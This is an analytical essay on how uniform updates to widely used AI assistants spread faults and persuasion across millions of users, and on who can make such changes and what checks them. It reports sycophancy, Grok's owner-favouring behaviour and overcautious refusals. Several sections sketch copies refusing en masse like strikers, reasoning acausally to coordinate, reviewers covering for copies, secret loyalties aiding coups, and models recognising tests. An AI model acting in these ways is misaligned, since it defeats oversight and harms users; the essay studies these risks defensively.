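Engineers have long known this problem as common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components meant to back each other up. Suppose an aircraft has three control computers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight. If they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a billion flights. If 5 per cent of each computer's failures come from a cause that disables all of them, such as a fault in their common software, all three will fail together about once in 20,000 flights. Adding a fourth identical computer would make almost no difference. Engineers therefore try to remove the shared causes, for instance by having separate teams write the software or using different makes of hardware.

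Running an assistant on several makes of chip, as Anthropic does, helps only with faults specific to one make, because a behavioural flaw in the model's weights will appear on all of them.

The parallel isn't exact, because most conversations aren't backups for one another. Your question about a lease has nothing to do with a stranger's question about a rash. The parallel fits well when you want a second opinion and ask an assistant the same question again in a new chat. If the two answers were independent and each was wrong 5 per cent of the time, both would be wrong once in 400 attempts. If their errors have exactly the same causes, both will be wrong once in 20 attempts, and the second answer will only have made you more confident. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two answers, both will be wrong about once in 38 attempts.

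Asking another company's assistant should help, though less than asking an unrelated person. Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models from several companies all tended to side with users more than humans did.

### Comparing notes and making repairs

Errors are also easier to find when many people share an assistant, because strangers who compare their conversations can spot a pattern. There would be no such pattern if they had consulted a million advisers who each made different mistakes.

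Dai and colleagues tested this on 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, covering the three years to November 2025. Their software sorted the posts by theme and tracked each theme's frequency. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about growing attached to it, began to rise soon after GPT‑4o's launch in May 2024. A monitoring method that used only the posts available at the time would have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before the flattering update drew wide attention to GPT‑4o's manner. Dai and colleagues designed the method after they knew what had happened, which makes early detection look easier than it would have been. Reddit's users also tend to be young, male and educated. Still, a median of 107 usable posts a day was enough to reveal a trend among hundreds of millions of users.

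The other advantage is that one repair fixes the assistant for every user. OpenAI needed about a day to replace the flattering model, whereas retraining a million human advisers would take years, and some would refuse. But a repair changes only future answers, so it can't undo decisions people have already made on the assistant's advice, such as quitting a job.

People may keep repeating an error after the assistant has stopped making it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested this with a mock medical task in which participants classified tissue images with help from a fictitious AI that made systematic mistakes. People who had worked with its advice went on to make the same kind of mistake without it. The task was artificial, and an error about an image is simpler than a belief about one's marriage, but the result is still a good reason to tell users what was wrong with an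 update as well as withdrawing it.

### How far a slanted assistant moves opinion

Sycophancy pushes each user towards what they already think, so its effects on opinion may partly cancel across a population. A political slant, like the ones the New York Times measured in Grok, pushes all users in the same direction. Several experiments have measured how much people's opinions shift.

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each participant talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT‑3.5 without knowing that other versions existed. The researchers created the slant by adding text before each message, much as a provider could with a system prompt.

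In the first task, participants asked the model questions to learn about obscure political subjects, such as covenant marriage. Among Democrats, talking to the conservative version rather than the neutral one multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift in opinion by about 2.7 (a coefficient of 0.98). On subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative version multiplied those odds by about four in both parties. The liberal version had no measurable effect on these subjects, apparently because the neutral version had already moved people to the left. A provider may therefore shift its users' opinions without intending to slant the model.

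In the second task, participants divided a city's budget, got the model's comments and then revised their figures. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose model disagreed with their party.

| Spending | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
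| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These are large changes after a short chat. Participants who recognised the bias changed just as much as those who didn't, but those who said they knew more about AI changed slightly less.

An assistant can also influence people through the wording it suggests as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, which changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

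Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes a larger follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and others, with 2,582 participants. In its first experiment, people wrote about standardised testing while the software suggested phrases in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions were nearly half a point closer to the software's position than those of people who wrote alone. Even the people who accepted no suggestions, about 30 per cent, shifted towards it. A plain list of the same arguments had less effect, so new information alone doesn't explain the shift. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the plausible explanation that people who write with such a tool stop searching their memory for ideas and start judging the ones on the screen.

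In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) cite live debates in which GPT‑4, given basic facts about its opponent, was more persuasive than humans about 64 per cent of the time. They also argue that settings such as memory and tone can change how much weight people give to an assistant's claims. If they are right, an update that only makes an assistant warmer could make its existing errors more convincing.

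The largest of these experiments measured actions as well as opinions. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults for two studies. An AI model tried to persuade some of them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, in conversations averaging seven minutes. In the first study, these people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral, and in the second they were 19.7 points more likely.

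The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A survey of opinions could therefore miss much of a slanted assistant's effect.

### What happens when users know about the slant

A strong uniform slant is unlikely to stay secret for long, and knowing about it can make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view, and agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased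 against their party, agreement still fell by 0.86 points, which is 28 per cent less. These people also wrote more and argued back more.

In the autocomplete study, by contrast, warnings made no difference, whether people read them before or after writing. The two results are compatible because someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can dispute its claims, but a half-finished sentence contains little to dispute. The warning about party bias also gave people a reason to be hostile, which a general notice about slanted suggestions may not.

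### Why laboratory effects can't be multiplied by users

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that large numbers of people using the same biased model could sway a whole population. That could happen, but the experiments don't show how far the population would move, and we can't work it out by multiplying an effect they measured by the number of people who use an assistant.

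Multiplying the 19.7-point effect on petitions by ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 gives an absurd estimate of nearly 100 million extra signatures, because it assumes that every user spends seven minutes discussing a petition with a model instructed to make them sign. If one user in 200 discussed something comparable in a given week, and the effect outside the laboratory were a quarter as large, the estimate would be about 125,000. Nobody knows the true value of either fraction, and together these two assumptions reduce the estimate by a factor of 800.

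Hackenburg and colleagues stress that they paid participants for their attention, and they think the main obstacle to persuasion at scale may be getting people to engage at all. This is less reassuring for a popular assistant than for a political campaign, because people already choose to use the assistant. But nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT conversations are about practical guidance, information or writing, and few of those leave much room for a political slant.

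The slants in the experiments were also stronger than most accidental ones would be, because the researchers instructed the models to take sides. Fisher and colleagues chose subjects that few participants knew about, where opinions are easiest to change. Outside the laboratory, people hear from friends, newspapers and rival assistants between chats. The effects of repeated conversations don't simply add up, because an assistant can't do much more to persuade someone who already agrees with it.

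These studies could also underestimate the effect on people's opinions. The autocomplete study measured opinions only in the short term, and months of small nudges might change them more than one session does. Most of the studies used American or British participants, but OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* found that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. People in the poorest countries might be more or less easily persuaded than the participants were.

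A small effect can matter if it pushes everyone the same way. Suppose that 200,000 of ten million voters, or 2 per cent, change sides because of what an adviser told them. If the advisers are independent and equally likely to push either way, the changes nearly cancel, and the margin typically moves by about 900 votes. If the same 200,000 voters all use one assistant that favours one side, the margin moves by 400,000.

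A provider could measure the real effect more directly than any laboratory study. If it picks the first users of a staged rollout at random, it can survey them and a sample of the other users on a few questions whose answers the update might affect. Detecting a shift of one or two points would require many respondents, but a company with a billion users can find enough.

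## Whether an assistant that changes everywhere at once acts as one agent

Each conversation with an assistant is a separate run of the model, normally with no access to the others. People still say that "Grok" praised Hitler or that "ChatGPT" became a flatterer, as if each were a single speaker. This is convenient, but it also suggests an agent with aims of its own. If such an agent existed, rolling back a bad update might not be enough to correct the problem, because the agent could look for another way to achieve its aims.

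Four things are easy to confuse. Behaviour is *correlated* if you can infer something about what one copy is doing from what another does, as when people in a street all put up their umbrellas because it starts to rain. *Central steering* means that one party has set many copies to behave alike, and the copies don't respond to one another, as when a supermarket has all its cashiers ask for a loyalty card. In *coordination*, each copy adjusts to what the others do or to what it expects them to do, like two people carrying a sofa downstairs. *Single agency* requires common aims that the whole pursues, as when a firm loses a supplier and finds another.

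Correlation is the weakest of the four signs that an assistant acts as one agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents can't work together unless their choices are correlated. But a common cause can also correlate the choices of agents that aren't working together. Similar behaviour is also a poor sign of coordination because agents working together may need to act differently, as when two people carry a sofa and one walks backwards.

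Changing one copy and watching the rest is more revealing. When two people are carrying a sofa and one lets go, the other has to react, whereas cashiers carry on if a colleague stops asking about loyalty cards. OpenAI made a small test of this kind possible when it explained why ChatGPT mentioned goblins. It published a command that any programmer can use to start Codex without the instructions against mentioning them. Using the command doesn't affect anybody else's copy, so the others go on avoiding goblins.

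### The argument for one actor

The case for treating a provider's assistant as one actor has four steps:

1. One change altered the assistant's conduct in all its conversations.
2. The change pushed in one direction.
3. A common push can have a collective effect even if no copy knows about the others.
4. Whatever has such effects under one controlling source should be treated as one actor.

At least one provider already accepts the point about collective effects. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, warns that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society much more than one person doing the same. The effects might include "a homogenization of views".

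The document applies similar reasoning to honesty. Suppose a kind lie comforts 99 people in 100, and the other one finds out it was a lie. A person who tells it once probably won't be caught, but an assistant that tells it in a million conversations a day gives 10,000 people a day a reason to doubt everything else it says. So a provider has to judge one copy's habit as a rule for all the copies, whether or not they make up a single agent.

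### Testing the steps on three cases

In the three clearest cases, the update changed the odds of a certain kind of answer by an amount that depended on the conversation, and none changed the assistant's behaviour in every conversation. Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025 came from its account on X, the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 had little effect on answers to routine questions, and most of the mentions of goblins appeared in one optional personality. This weaker claim is enough for the rest of the argument, because a collective effect only requires many conversations to change.

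Whether a change pushed in one direction depends on what you measure. Suppose two neighbours quarrel over a hedge, and a flattering assistant tells each of them that they are right. The two answers about the hedge cancel out, but judging by the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, both neighbours are now less willing to back down. The April update therefore had a clear direction in how people treat one another and perhaps none in politics. Grok's instruction did have a political direction, since somebody wanted a specific answer, though it had hardly any in replies about a baseball player. Mentions of goblins increased steadily but served no purpose.

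The claim about collective effects is the most convincing. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Suppose a town has 200 restaurants with 20 tables each, and 500 people use this assistant. If the copies serving the same 20 people book first at every restaurant, those people hold all 4,000 tables, and the other 480 can't get one until the extra reservations are cancelled. The copies cause this shortage without having it as a goal or having any information about each other.

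Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* draws a parallel with European colonisers, who often acted without explicit coordination or consciously shared goals but reshaped whole continents because they had common assumptions and incentives. The parallel supports the claim that a collective effect needs no common plan. It also shows that a large, coherent effect can arise without a controlling source, and so isn't evidence of one.

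Hammond and colleagues call these effects accumulation. They distinguish it from emergence, in which a group does something that none of its members does alone. Mound-building by termites is emergent because a single termite can't build a mound. A single copy of GPT‑4o could already flatter somebody, so a million copies produced more flattery but no new ability.

### Where to look for the aims

The last step of the argument depends on what "actor" means. According to List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an intentional agent must meet at least three conditions. It must have states that represent how things are, have states that encode how it would like them to be, and be able to act on the two together. List thinks we are provisionally justified in regarding a group as such an agent if we can't make sense of its behaviour otherwise. Firms and states plausibly pass this test.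 Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street fail it, and so do striking workers, even if they share certain intentions, because the agents are still the individual workers.

OpenAI easily passes List's test for group agency, because it is hard to explain its decisions without mentioning what it wanted and believed. It launched the April 2025 update because it wanted a better model and believed its trial results, and it weighed flattery against coding skill when it chose which version to restore. Some of its own testers had objected to the launch, but List allows for disagreement among a group's members, provided that we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does overall. This does not require a corporate mind separate from the staff. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List says that a book written with Philip Pettit gives group agency "individualistic" foundations.

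The copies of GPT‑4o, taken together, fail the test. How OpenAI trained the model and what each user typed explain the copies' behaviour, and attributing a shared goal to them adds nothing to that explanation. There is also no sign that they defended such a goal. After OpenAI changed the prompt to curb the flattery, nobody reported that some copies flattered more to make up for the others. The argument therefore establishes that the provider is a single actor that can affect a great many users at once, but not that the copies are one agent.

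### Is the actor simply the company?

Many people would say that the company acted, or in Grok's case an employee who got round code review in the middle of the night, and for assigning responsibility they are largely right. But nobody at OpenAI chose the flattery or the goblins, and even someone who knew all the company's aims could not have predicted the goblins. A company can be responsible for behaviour it didn't intend, and anyone who hopes to prevent another such episode has to study how the model is trained as well as what the company wants.

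Intention also matters in law. Hammond and colleagues note that if neither the developer nor the user intended a harm or should reasonably have expected it, neither may be liable. That defence gets weaker with each such episode. OpenAI could say in April 2025 that it hadn't foreseen what its combined changes would do, although its own guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. A company that gives too much weight to user approval now would find it much harder to say it hadn't foreseen the result.

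*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) divides the legal problem into "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human who can answer for it, and "thick" identity, which picks out the AI agents themselves as stable units with coherent goals. In its opening story, set in 2030, someone at home lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The reader has to decide whether the eighteen Claudes are one agent, eighteen agents, or parts of a larger agent that includes the other companies' models.

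Thin identity is comparatively easy to establish after a uniform change, because everybody knows who runs Grok or ChatGPT. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity won't be enough once AIs work for long periods with little supervision, since punishing people does little to prevent acts they couldn't foresee or control. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, which could hold property and be sued. The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with others that shared their goals. An agent's boundaries would then depend on its goals and resources rather than on shared weights.

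Copies of the same assistant can now work for people on opposite sides of a dispute. One copy of Claude may be drafting a landlord's eviction letter while another helps the tenant fight it. Both copies aim to help their user, but they share an aim only in the sense that opposing barristers both want to win.

### One tree or 47,000

Another objection is that the answers differ too much to come from one agent. A bereaved user and a programmer who write to the same model on the same afternoon get different advice in different tones. Chalmers's position in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* supports this objection. In his view, we are talking to "quasi-agents", which have something like beliefs and desires, rather than to the model in the abstract. Each quasi-agent belongs to the thread of a conversation and its memory.

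Kulveit is less willing to settle on one unit. The essay is named after Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. If one trunk is cut down, the rest stay standing, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. An AI might similarly be the conversation, the model behind it, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through many updates. Kulveit thinks human habits of thought lead us to credit AIs with more stable aims than they have, and to overlook how similar systems might cooperate without a common self.

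The best unit of analysis for a uniform change depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why ChatGPT gave a particular widow bad advice should read that conversation, while someone who wants to know why it became more flattering in a single weekend should study the model. People who mourned GPT‑4o evidently cared about a character that persisted from one conversation to the next. These choices are compatible, and differences in context between conversations don't rule out a common cause.

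Copies do sometimes respond to one another. In July 2025 Grok read its own hateful posts in the threads it was answering, and Grok 4 later came across some of them in a web search. This is the closest any of the episodes came to coordination. But Grok matched the tone of other people's posts in the same way, and nothing suggests that it treated its own earlier posts as coming from a partner.

### If every copy refused on the same day

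Suppose landlords in one country use AI assistants to write 10,000 eviction letters a day, and one assistant writes 6,000 of them. Then one morning, every copy of that assistant starts declining to write them.

If rival assistants will still write the letters and 95 per cent of the affected landlords switch, 5,700 get what they wanted after a few minutes' annoyance. The refusal stops or delays the other 300 letters, 3 per cent of the total, and the provider loses some customers. If there is no other assistant and this one normally writes all 10,000, every request fails. The landlords can still fill in a printed form or pay a solicitor, so the refusal delays them and adds work or expense. It would amount to a veto only for work that people can no longer do without an assistant, or can't do in time.

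Counting rivals by brand would overstate the number of independent alternatives. Training a leading model is so expensive that Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a small number of similar models. Five letter-writing apps that use the same model would all stop on the same Monday. Separate models could also fail together if similar training had made them likely to refuse the same requests.

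It also matters a good deal whether the assistant refuses openly. Anthropic wants Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", which may decline a task without giving its reasons but must not secretly do it badly. A landlord who is openly refused knows to go elsewhere. If the assistant instead wrote 6,000 subtly defective letters, few landlords would see the problem and switch to a competitor, and a court might throw the cases out weeks later.

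None of these figures shows why the copies refused, and the effect on landlords that Monday would be the same whatever the reason. The provider might have added a line to the prompt, or training might have accidentally made the model overcautious, as apparently happened with Gemini. Each copy might have separately concluded that the letters were wrong. Or each might have refused because it expected the others to, hoping that together they could force a change in housing policy.

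The difference would appear when somebody tried to end the refusal. If a line in the prompt was the cause, deleting it would be enough. A copy with a settled objection would go on refusing even if it learned that every other copy had given in. A copy that was in effect on strike would be much more likely to go back to work if it learned this, because a strike by one worker achieves nothing. By List's standard, even a strike would be coordination without single agency. The copies would count as one agent only if we needed the aims of the whole to explain what happened, for instance if they began delaying tenancy checks after the provider had forced them to write the letters.

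### Systems that might coordinate by choice

More capable systems might be able to behave like strikers without exchanging messages. Hammond and colleagues describe how some decision theorists think an agent should reason when it faces another very like itself. Suppose two copies must each either cooperate with the other or exploit it. If both cooperate, each scores 3, and if both exploit, each scores 1. If only one exploits, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever choice that is.

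Expected score from cooperating = 3*p*

Expected score from exploiting = *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent). Between two strangers *p* may well be lower than that, but between two runs of the same weights on the same question it could be close to 1. Opponents of this reasoning reply that neither copy's choice affects the other's, so exploiting earns more whatever the other does. This may be correct as philosophy, but it offers little practical reassurance if a model has learned to reason the other way.

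Kulveit makes the same point with an experiment in which you hold a toothpick in each hand and make your hands duel. A real fight is hard because you know too much about what each hand will do, but a fake one is easy to stage. Some safety methods depend on one AI checking or opposing another, and they may fail if both come from the same model. A reviewer that passes another copy's faulty code might be covering for it, or might just have the same blind spot. The episodes provide plenty of evidence of shared faults but no evidence of cover-ups.

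*The Pando Problem* also suggests that a shared prediction might be enough for copies to act together. If each copy predicts that systems like itself will refuse a certain order, and uses that prediction to guide its own conduct, all of them may refuse without communicating. This idea is speculative, and it would require a model to know that it has copies, expect them to reason as it does, and care about a result that they could achieve only together. Ordinary helpfulness doesn't give the copies a shared goal, since each serves its own user, but concern for society as a whole might. Providers have good reasons to want models with that concern, as Anthropic does, even though it would also give every copy the same goal.

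In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent. Deliberate teamwork among agents has since become a product feature. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one complex task. Such a team coordinates by any definition, and it may pass List's test during the job. But it works for one user on one task, which is very different from coordination among the copies in millions of unrelated conversations.

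We can't judge from the episodes of 2024 to 2026 how likely such an understanding is. None of the changes depended on copies reasoning about other copies, so the lack of coordination is weak evidence about models that can reason that way and have a motive to. The episodes do show how the tendency would spread if training ever produced it. It would reach every user of the new version within days, as the flattery did, and like the goblins it might at first seem too minor to worry about.

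Before release, a provider could test whether a model behaves differently when it believes other copies are running. It could give the model the same requests under two system prompts, one stating that no other copy is running and the other that a million copies are answering the same request at that moment. If the model refused 2 per cent of the requests in both conditions, its belief about the other copies would have no visible effect. If it refused 10 per cent when told about the other copies, the provider would have found an effect of that belief, which none of these episodes contained. The test would be weaker if the model recognised that it was being tested, which a model capable of this kind of reasoning might do.

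## Who can change an assistant for everyone, and what checks them

The copies of an assistant don't appear to steer themselves, so its behaviour depends on who can alter the model or the software around it. In February 2025 a single xAI employee, without asking anyone, told Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. In May an employee got round code review to add the instruction behind Grok's "white genocide" replies. Both employees changed the system prompt, which is the easiest part of an assistant for one person to change. Retraining a model involves the people who prepare the data, run the training, test the result and load it onto servers, so a lone employee would have to persuade or deceive many colleagues.

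An executive can change an assistant without bypassing anyone. Musk disliked Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, promised to fix it by morning, and the answer changed. A government can also prompt a change. Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika worldwide after an order that concerned only Italians' data.

More often, a team made the decision as part of its ordinary work. Google's staff tuned Gemini to vary the people in its pictures, OpenAI launched the flattering update despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort. These teams meant to change something but misjudged the effects. In the goblin episode, nobody intended the change. OpenAI's staff chose the reward signal, but training with it produced a habit that took them months to explain.

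### Loyalty to a small group

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that control over advanced AI could help a small group seize power. They reason that anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems take over enough of that work, whoever controls them needs far fewer willing people.

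They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly build AI systems that obey the leader rather than the law or the institution. Someone could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until it can serve that person's interests. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks. A secret loyalty could also pass to later models, because companies use their models to help build the next ones.

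The Grok incidents support one premise of this argument, that the controls inside an AI company can be weak. An employee changed a public assistant in the middle of the night, and its owner could have an unwelcome answer replaced within a day. Grok 4 also looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, without being instructed to. A model can therefore come to favour its owner without anyone conspiring to make it do so, and an investigator who looks only for a guilty person or a suspicious instruction would miss this.

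But the incidents provide little evidence about the rest of the argument. Grok was answering questions on a social network, whereas a coup would require AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials. A slanted assistant is more likely to help a group in an election than in a coup, and the size of that effect remains very uncertain after the experiments on persuasion.

An obvious reply is that the crude changes failed. People noticed the South Africa replies within hours, and X users found the February instruction within days of Grok 3's release. A conspirator who made a change this crude could expect to be exposed before it achieved much.

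Users can expose crude changes by posting odd answers, but a careful insider would make a subtler change. Someone who wanted an assistant to favour one candidate could alter only its answers about that contest, which might make up one conversation in 1,000, and raise the share that favour the candidate from 50 to 55 per cent. Each answer would look normal, so users would have nothing to post. Some known cases took months to notice, which suggests that the episodes we know about are a poor guide to how often subtle changes succeed.

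A subtle slant can still be detected. Someone who asked both versions the right question could reliably detect that shift with about 1,600 answers from each. Finding that many answers on the subject by reading conversations at random would take about 1.6 million conversations from each version, so the insider is relying on nobody asking the right question. A slant in the weights would also require accomplices or a way to deceive colleagues, and one in the prompt could leak. Nobody has shown that any company has planted such a slant, and the argument is a good reason to check for one but not to assume that it exists.

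### What each check would have caught

Requiring a second person to approve every edit would probably have stopped xAI's February instruction, unless that person had also thought the instruction would help. In May the company had such a rule and someone evaded it, so the servers themselves should reject any prompt that lacks a second approval. This check is much weaker against an owner, because the reviewer works for the owner. It also misses mistakes that look harmless, like the Claude Code bug, which several reviewers passed.

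Publishing the prompt lets outsiders do some of the reviewing. They could see the line about politically incorrect claims more than a day before the worst of Grok's antisemitic posts, though they had no power to stop the edit. Publication would not have exposed the retired instructions that xAI's code added on 7 July, because they weren't in the published text. An outside auditor could find such additions by comparing the published prompt with what the servers send to the model. Neither step would have helped with the flattering update, which changed the model's weights.

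Behaviour tests that can block a launch would have caught the most serious accidents. A list of historical subjects would have caught Gemini's historically inaccurate images of Vikings, and a sycophancy test would probably have stopped the April update. The tests need to cover prompt edits as well as new models. The New York Times measured Grok's political shifts with only 41 questions, and a company could run a test that size before every edit. But tests can't restrain an owner who also decides what counts as a pass. When Grok started answering that the left had been more violent, for example, Musk might well have counted that answer as a pass.

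A staged rollout limits the damage and gives people time to notice it. If a full release of the May prompt produced 1,000 strange posts in a morning, using it for only 1 per cent of Grok's replies would have produced about ten. But staging would not have been enough to stop the flattering update, because the users in OpenAI's trial liked it.

Release notes make complaints easier to interpret. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's effort, it displayed a notice, so users who disliked the new behaviour knew what to blame. OpenAI said very little about the April update, so people had to work out from screenshots that ChatGPT had changed. Even before a company finds a fault, it can say when it changed the model, which helps users connect strange behaviour to the update. However, an insider who wanted to hide a change would leave it out of the release notes.

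Outside monitoring is the best check on people at the top of a company, since they don't control it. A university or newspaper can put the same questions to an assistant every week and publish the differences. This would have detected Grok's shift in July 2025, and it could have detected GPT‑4o's flattery if someone had been measuring sycophancy beforehand. The monitor has to use the public app, because the version for software developers can behave differently. It also has to keep some questions private, or the provider could train the model to answer them well.

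The last check is choice, which lets people avoid a fault but doesn't help detect it. Developers who had pinned an older version of GPT‑4o avoided the April update, and anyone tired of Grok's politics could use Claude. The threat of losing customers gives a provider a real incentive to fix faults that customers dislike. This incentive is weak when customers enjoy the fault, as many people enjoy flattery, or can't see it. It also depends on what the company sells to whom. For example, xAI offered businesses a more neutral Grok than it gave the public.

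No single check covers everything. A second approval, enforced by the servers, is easy to add and stops an employee from changing the assistant alone. Tests that block a release when they fail stop most accidents. If the owner changes the assistant deliberately, only outside monitoring and alternatives that users can realistically switch to help much.

### Why a small trial misses rare harm

Some harms are too rare for a small trial to reveal. If a new version gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations and the provider tries it in 10,000, the chance that all of them go well is:

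(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

The trial therefore has only about a 10 per cent chance of showing even one case.

A clean result is also weaker evidence than it seems. Let *p* be the true rate of harm and *n* the number of conversations in the trial. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of *p* at which a clean trial would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

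After 10,000 conversations without a case, the provider can rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate in this example. The provider would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case.

A large provider can get that many conversations quickly. If an assistant has 500 million conversations a day, a rollout to 1 per cent of users produces 5 million a day, including about 50 with the dangerous answer. A full release would produce 5,000 dangerous answers a day. At this scale, the main difficulty is recognising the harm. During the 1 per cent rollout, a program that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would flag about 5,000 a day alongside the 50 real cases. If an update doubled the real cases to 100, the total would rise from 5,050 to 5,100, but two such daily totals typically differ by about 100 through chance.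 Staff would have to read the flagged conversations to see the increase, and privacy rules may limit how many they can read.

### Slow releases and slow repairs

Slower releases expose fewer people to a bad change, but they also delay good ones. Suppose a provider gives each update to 1 per cent of users for two days, then 10 per cent for two days, then 50 per cent for two days, and then everyone. If the update is bad and the provider withdraws it after three days, the average user has had it for 0.12 days. An immediate release to everyone would have made that three days, or 25 times as long. A smaller audience might take longer to notice the fault, but even if the provider took five days to withdraw the update, the average exposure would be 0.72 days.

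If the update repairs a fault that everyone already has, the same schedule leaves the average user with the fault for about 4.8 days longer than an immediate release would. This delay can do serious harm. Each week of extra caution before the October 2025 safety update meant worse answers from the older version for the million or more people who, by OpenAI's estimate, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent.

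A provider should therefore release some changes faster than others. It can return to an earlier version quickly, because it already knows how that version behaves. A new repair should get at least a short trial, since it can introduce another fault. That trial should be shorter when the existing harm is severe, while a change that only makes the assistant more talkative can wait.

### What the law covered in late 2026

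These checks are mostly voluntary. The main laws on advanced AI models deal with severe harm, and the clearest official demands about an assistant's personality are in a letter from state attorneys general. The table shows how each would apply to a change that reaches all users at once.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | More flattering personality | Political slant | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
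| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force; fines possible since August | Only if it poses a systemic risk | Only if it poses a systemic risk | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | No | No | Yes, above a high threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No | Yes, above the same threshold |
| Attorneys general's letter | A demand based on existing state laws | Yes | Only if answers are false or misleading | Yes, if such answers cause it |

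### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Article 3(65) defines these risks partly by a model's reach and its effects on society, which fits a change that affects millions of people. But the risk must also be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", and a company could argue that flattery is not, because much weaker models flatter people too.

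The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An amending law also gave the Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). These systems should include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Models released before 2 August 2025, such as GPT‑4o, have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

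The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code that sets out how to meet these duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example. A strong political slant could count as harmful manipulation or as harm to democratic processes. Flattery could count as a risk to public health if it fed delusions on a large scale.

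The provider makes most of these judgments itself. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter tests at "trigger points" afterwards. Each provider defines its own trigger points, for instance by time or by the amount of training. A provider must also review its safety framework if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, and a material change in a model's tendencies can be such a reason. Retraining that made a model much more manipulative should therefore prompt a review, but a provider might decide that a warmer tone doesn't require one.

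It is less clear how the safety chapter applies to prompt edits. Samwald and colleagues limit the chapter to models and exclude AI systems, the products built on those models. They add that assessments should consider the software around a model as far as a company can reasonably foresee it. A company could foresee that an assistant will have a system prompt, but it could hardly have assessed in advance a line that an employee slipped in at 3:15 am.

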